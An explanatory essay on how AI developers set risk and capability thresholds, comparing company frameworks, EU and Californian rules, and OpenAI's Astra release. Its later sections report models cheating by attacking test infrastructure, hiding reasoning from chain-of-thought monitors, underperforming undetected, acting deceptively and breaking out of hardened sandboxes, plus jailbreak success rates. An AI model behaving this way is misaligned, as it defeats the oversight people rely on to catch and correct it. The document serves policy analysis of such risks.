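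Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they are defined in terms of the harm people want to limit. A capability threshold will be too strict if hardly anyone could exploit the ability, and too lax if thousands could. A risk threshold also lets a company compare its spending on biological and cyber safeguards in the same terms.

The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A company under a strict limit would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures a plant needs.

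An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than one successful attack on a power grid per 1,000 years. Each year 200 groups would attempt an attack, a tenth of them could get past the model's safeguards, and the model would raise the chance of success for each of those groups by u. The limit is then

200 × 0.1 × u ≤ 0.001 per year,

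so u can be at most 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The developer would look for the level of hacking ability at which a model gives attackers that much help, and make it the capability threshold. With better safeguards, the threshold could be higher. If only one group in 1,000 got past them, the model could raise that group's chances by as much as one in 200.

Nobody knows these inputs well. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, and the share that gets through from 1 to 100 per cent, the most help the model could safely give ranges from one in 200 to one in two million. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting.

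### What the developers promise

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could base these thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Most had taken only the last of Koessler and colleagues' steps, setting capability thresholds without first defining how much risk they would accept.

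| Developer and version | What the company accepts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model at the High or Critical level, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model whose safeguards match its level of ability and keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" |
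| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model at a critical level of ability, if a safety case shows that the risk is manageable | An internal governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that, with safeguards, gives no significant help towards a listed catastrophe | Senior leaders |

None of these descriptions contains a probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does define severe harm, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. But without a probability, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would release a model if the chance of such harm were one in 100, or only if it were one in a million.

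OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the standard for High models as vague because it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

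OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to deploy a model. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough. Company leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, make the decision and can reject this advice. A committee of the board oversees them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

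Companies can also revise their promises. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The April 2025 version of its safety framework replaced that rule. It allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would then be assessing marginal risk against a baseline that changes as rivals release models.

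Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would hold back a model until adequate safeguards were in place. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It now publishes regular risk reports and separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument may be correct about competition, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend on what other companies do as well as on how dangerous the model is.

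### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasons and the passage they relied on.

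Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition. The researchers would also have given credit for a qualitative condition instead of a number, if outsiders could check it.

They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any of its rivals on every criterion. The median company could therefore make up much of its shortfall by adopting practices that rivals already use. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can hire an auditor and specify who can veto a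 release without any new science of AI.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their criteria also come from a model framework that some of them helped write, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable than the exact percentages, because anyone can check whether a framework states a limit.

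### What European and Californian law add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to more than most companies had offered. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that sets out and justifies their criteria for accepting each systemic risk. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based mainly on a model's abilities, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They must add a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

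The margin is there because tests can underestimate a model. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards once it can complete 50 per cent of a set of attack tasks. The model completes 40 per cent in testing, but users with better tools might raise that by 15 percentage points. With a margin of 15 points, the developer has to act at 35 per cent, which this model has already passed. The code requires a company to justify its margin and criteria, but lets the company choose them.

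According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Such a law makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A court could measure whether a company had blocked 99 per cent of attacks as promised, but it probably couldn't measure whether the company's safeguards were "appropriate".

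OpenAI now covers its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and sets out its own approach to the most serious risks in its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (September 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States on OpenAI's behalf. The proposed rules would be based on capability, so federal law would adopt the measure that the industry uses as a proxy for risk.

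### Astra reaches the highest level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after testing an upcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top level in its framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

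OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It did so while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, which is how a safety margin should work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described the burden of the company's new safeguards. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Automated monitors now checked its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests, which added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run those models. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

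Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the model behind the breach had not been monitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This exposes a weakness in capability thresholds, which are easier to check than risk thresholds but protect people only if the developer measures the model's abilities correctly and in time.

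In August the company also promised to extend the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment, but it released Astra without waiting for a new version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI also tried it on 20 recent flaws in a widely used browser component, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

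OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time when testers tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

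That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences, including software that monitors for misuse and tighter limits for suspicious accounts. Whether these layers are good enough together depends on how often they all fail, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

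The rest of the evidence was about what Astra might do by itself. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. No attempts in a hundred independent tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, added that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But it also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its chain of thought, the working notes that monitors read. It could also do badly on a test without being detected when researchers told it to do so on purpose. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come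 from misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the planted targets is better evidence of how it behaves, if the researchers judged this by what the model did and not by what it wrote.

These are mostly comparisons with Sol, and Astra is much better at hacking. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but did three times as much damage each time, the risk would be 50 per cent higher. Neither announcement estimates the remaining probability of severe harm or sets a limit for it. OpenAI may have made a sound decision, but outsiders can't check it against a standard the company set beforehand.

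Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

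The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a product when stopping is expensive. Capability thresholds alone did not decide the matter, because GPT-6 had already crossed the highest one and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI ruled out 6.1 because of how the model behaved. To judge whether the company kept to the same standard in November, an outsider would need to know which limit 6.1 exceeded and how 6.2 did on the same tests.

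### Safety cases for frontier models

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that could eventually require this kind of reasoning in writing. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

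Applying the requirement to training is an important change because a model can do damage before it has any customers. It is also closer to what Feakins and colleagues advise, which is to build the case throughout development.

Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that frontier safety cases usually rest on. A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. For an ordinary chatbot five years ago, the first argument alone might have been enough. OpenAI can't use it for Astra's hacking, because its own tests showed that Astra has the ability. It has to rely on the other two arguments, and the decline in monitorability weakens both, because monitoring is one of the safeguards and also helps developers find out how a model behaves.

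External reviewers of a safety case from Google DeepMind found that it lacked something more basic, a system model. A system model describes what an AI is connected to, who operates it and how its actions can lead to harm. For a coding agent, it would show which servers the agent can reach, who sees what it does and who can switch it off. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether the tests cover the ways the agent could do damage. Two companies could run the same agent with the same test scores, one on an isolated computer and the other with access to its customers' data, and the safety case would look equally strong for both.

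### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Developers can defend their lack of numerical limits by pointing out that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI cannot easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A probability built on guesses could also do harm, because managers might trust it for looking precise or adjust the assumptions until the result fell below the limit. Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues would still base most decisions on capability.

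Stelling and colleagues answer that a company's choice of safeguards already implies a limit, but outsiders can't see or challenge it. A written limit would also make it obvious if the company later lowered its standards.

The developers' point is a strong argument against letting one uncertain estimate decide a release, but a much weaker argument against having any limit, because choosing a limit does not require a forecast. A government does not need to know how many attackers there are to decide that it will tolerate at most one additional grid attack per 1,000 years.

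Even a very wide estimate can settle some cases. In the grid example, the most a model could safely raise attackers' chances of success was somewhere between one in 200 and one in two million. A model that raised them by one in 100 would exceed the limit even on the most optimistic assumptions, and one that raised them by one in ten million would meet it even on the most pessimistic. If the increase fell within the range, the developer would have to add safeguards or find better evidence, and could use the calculation to see which unknown mattered most. Estimates could still be manipulated, which is a reason to have someone outside the company make or check them.

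### Outside audits in the United States

The American government has begun to arrange outside checks through voluntary commitments rather than law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

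This could fill some of the gaps in governance that Stelling and colleagues found. An auditor could check whether a company ran the monitoring it had promised, and whether the executives who approved a release had seen the evidence against it. But if the January standards require each company to follow its own framework, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI's leaders had judged a risk "sufficiently" small, but would have no limit to check that judgment against.
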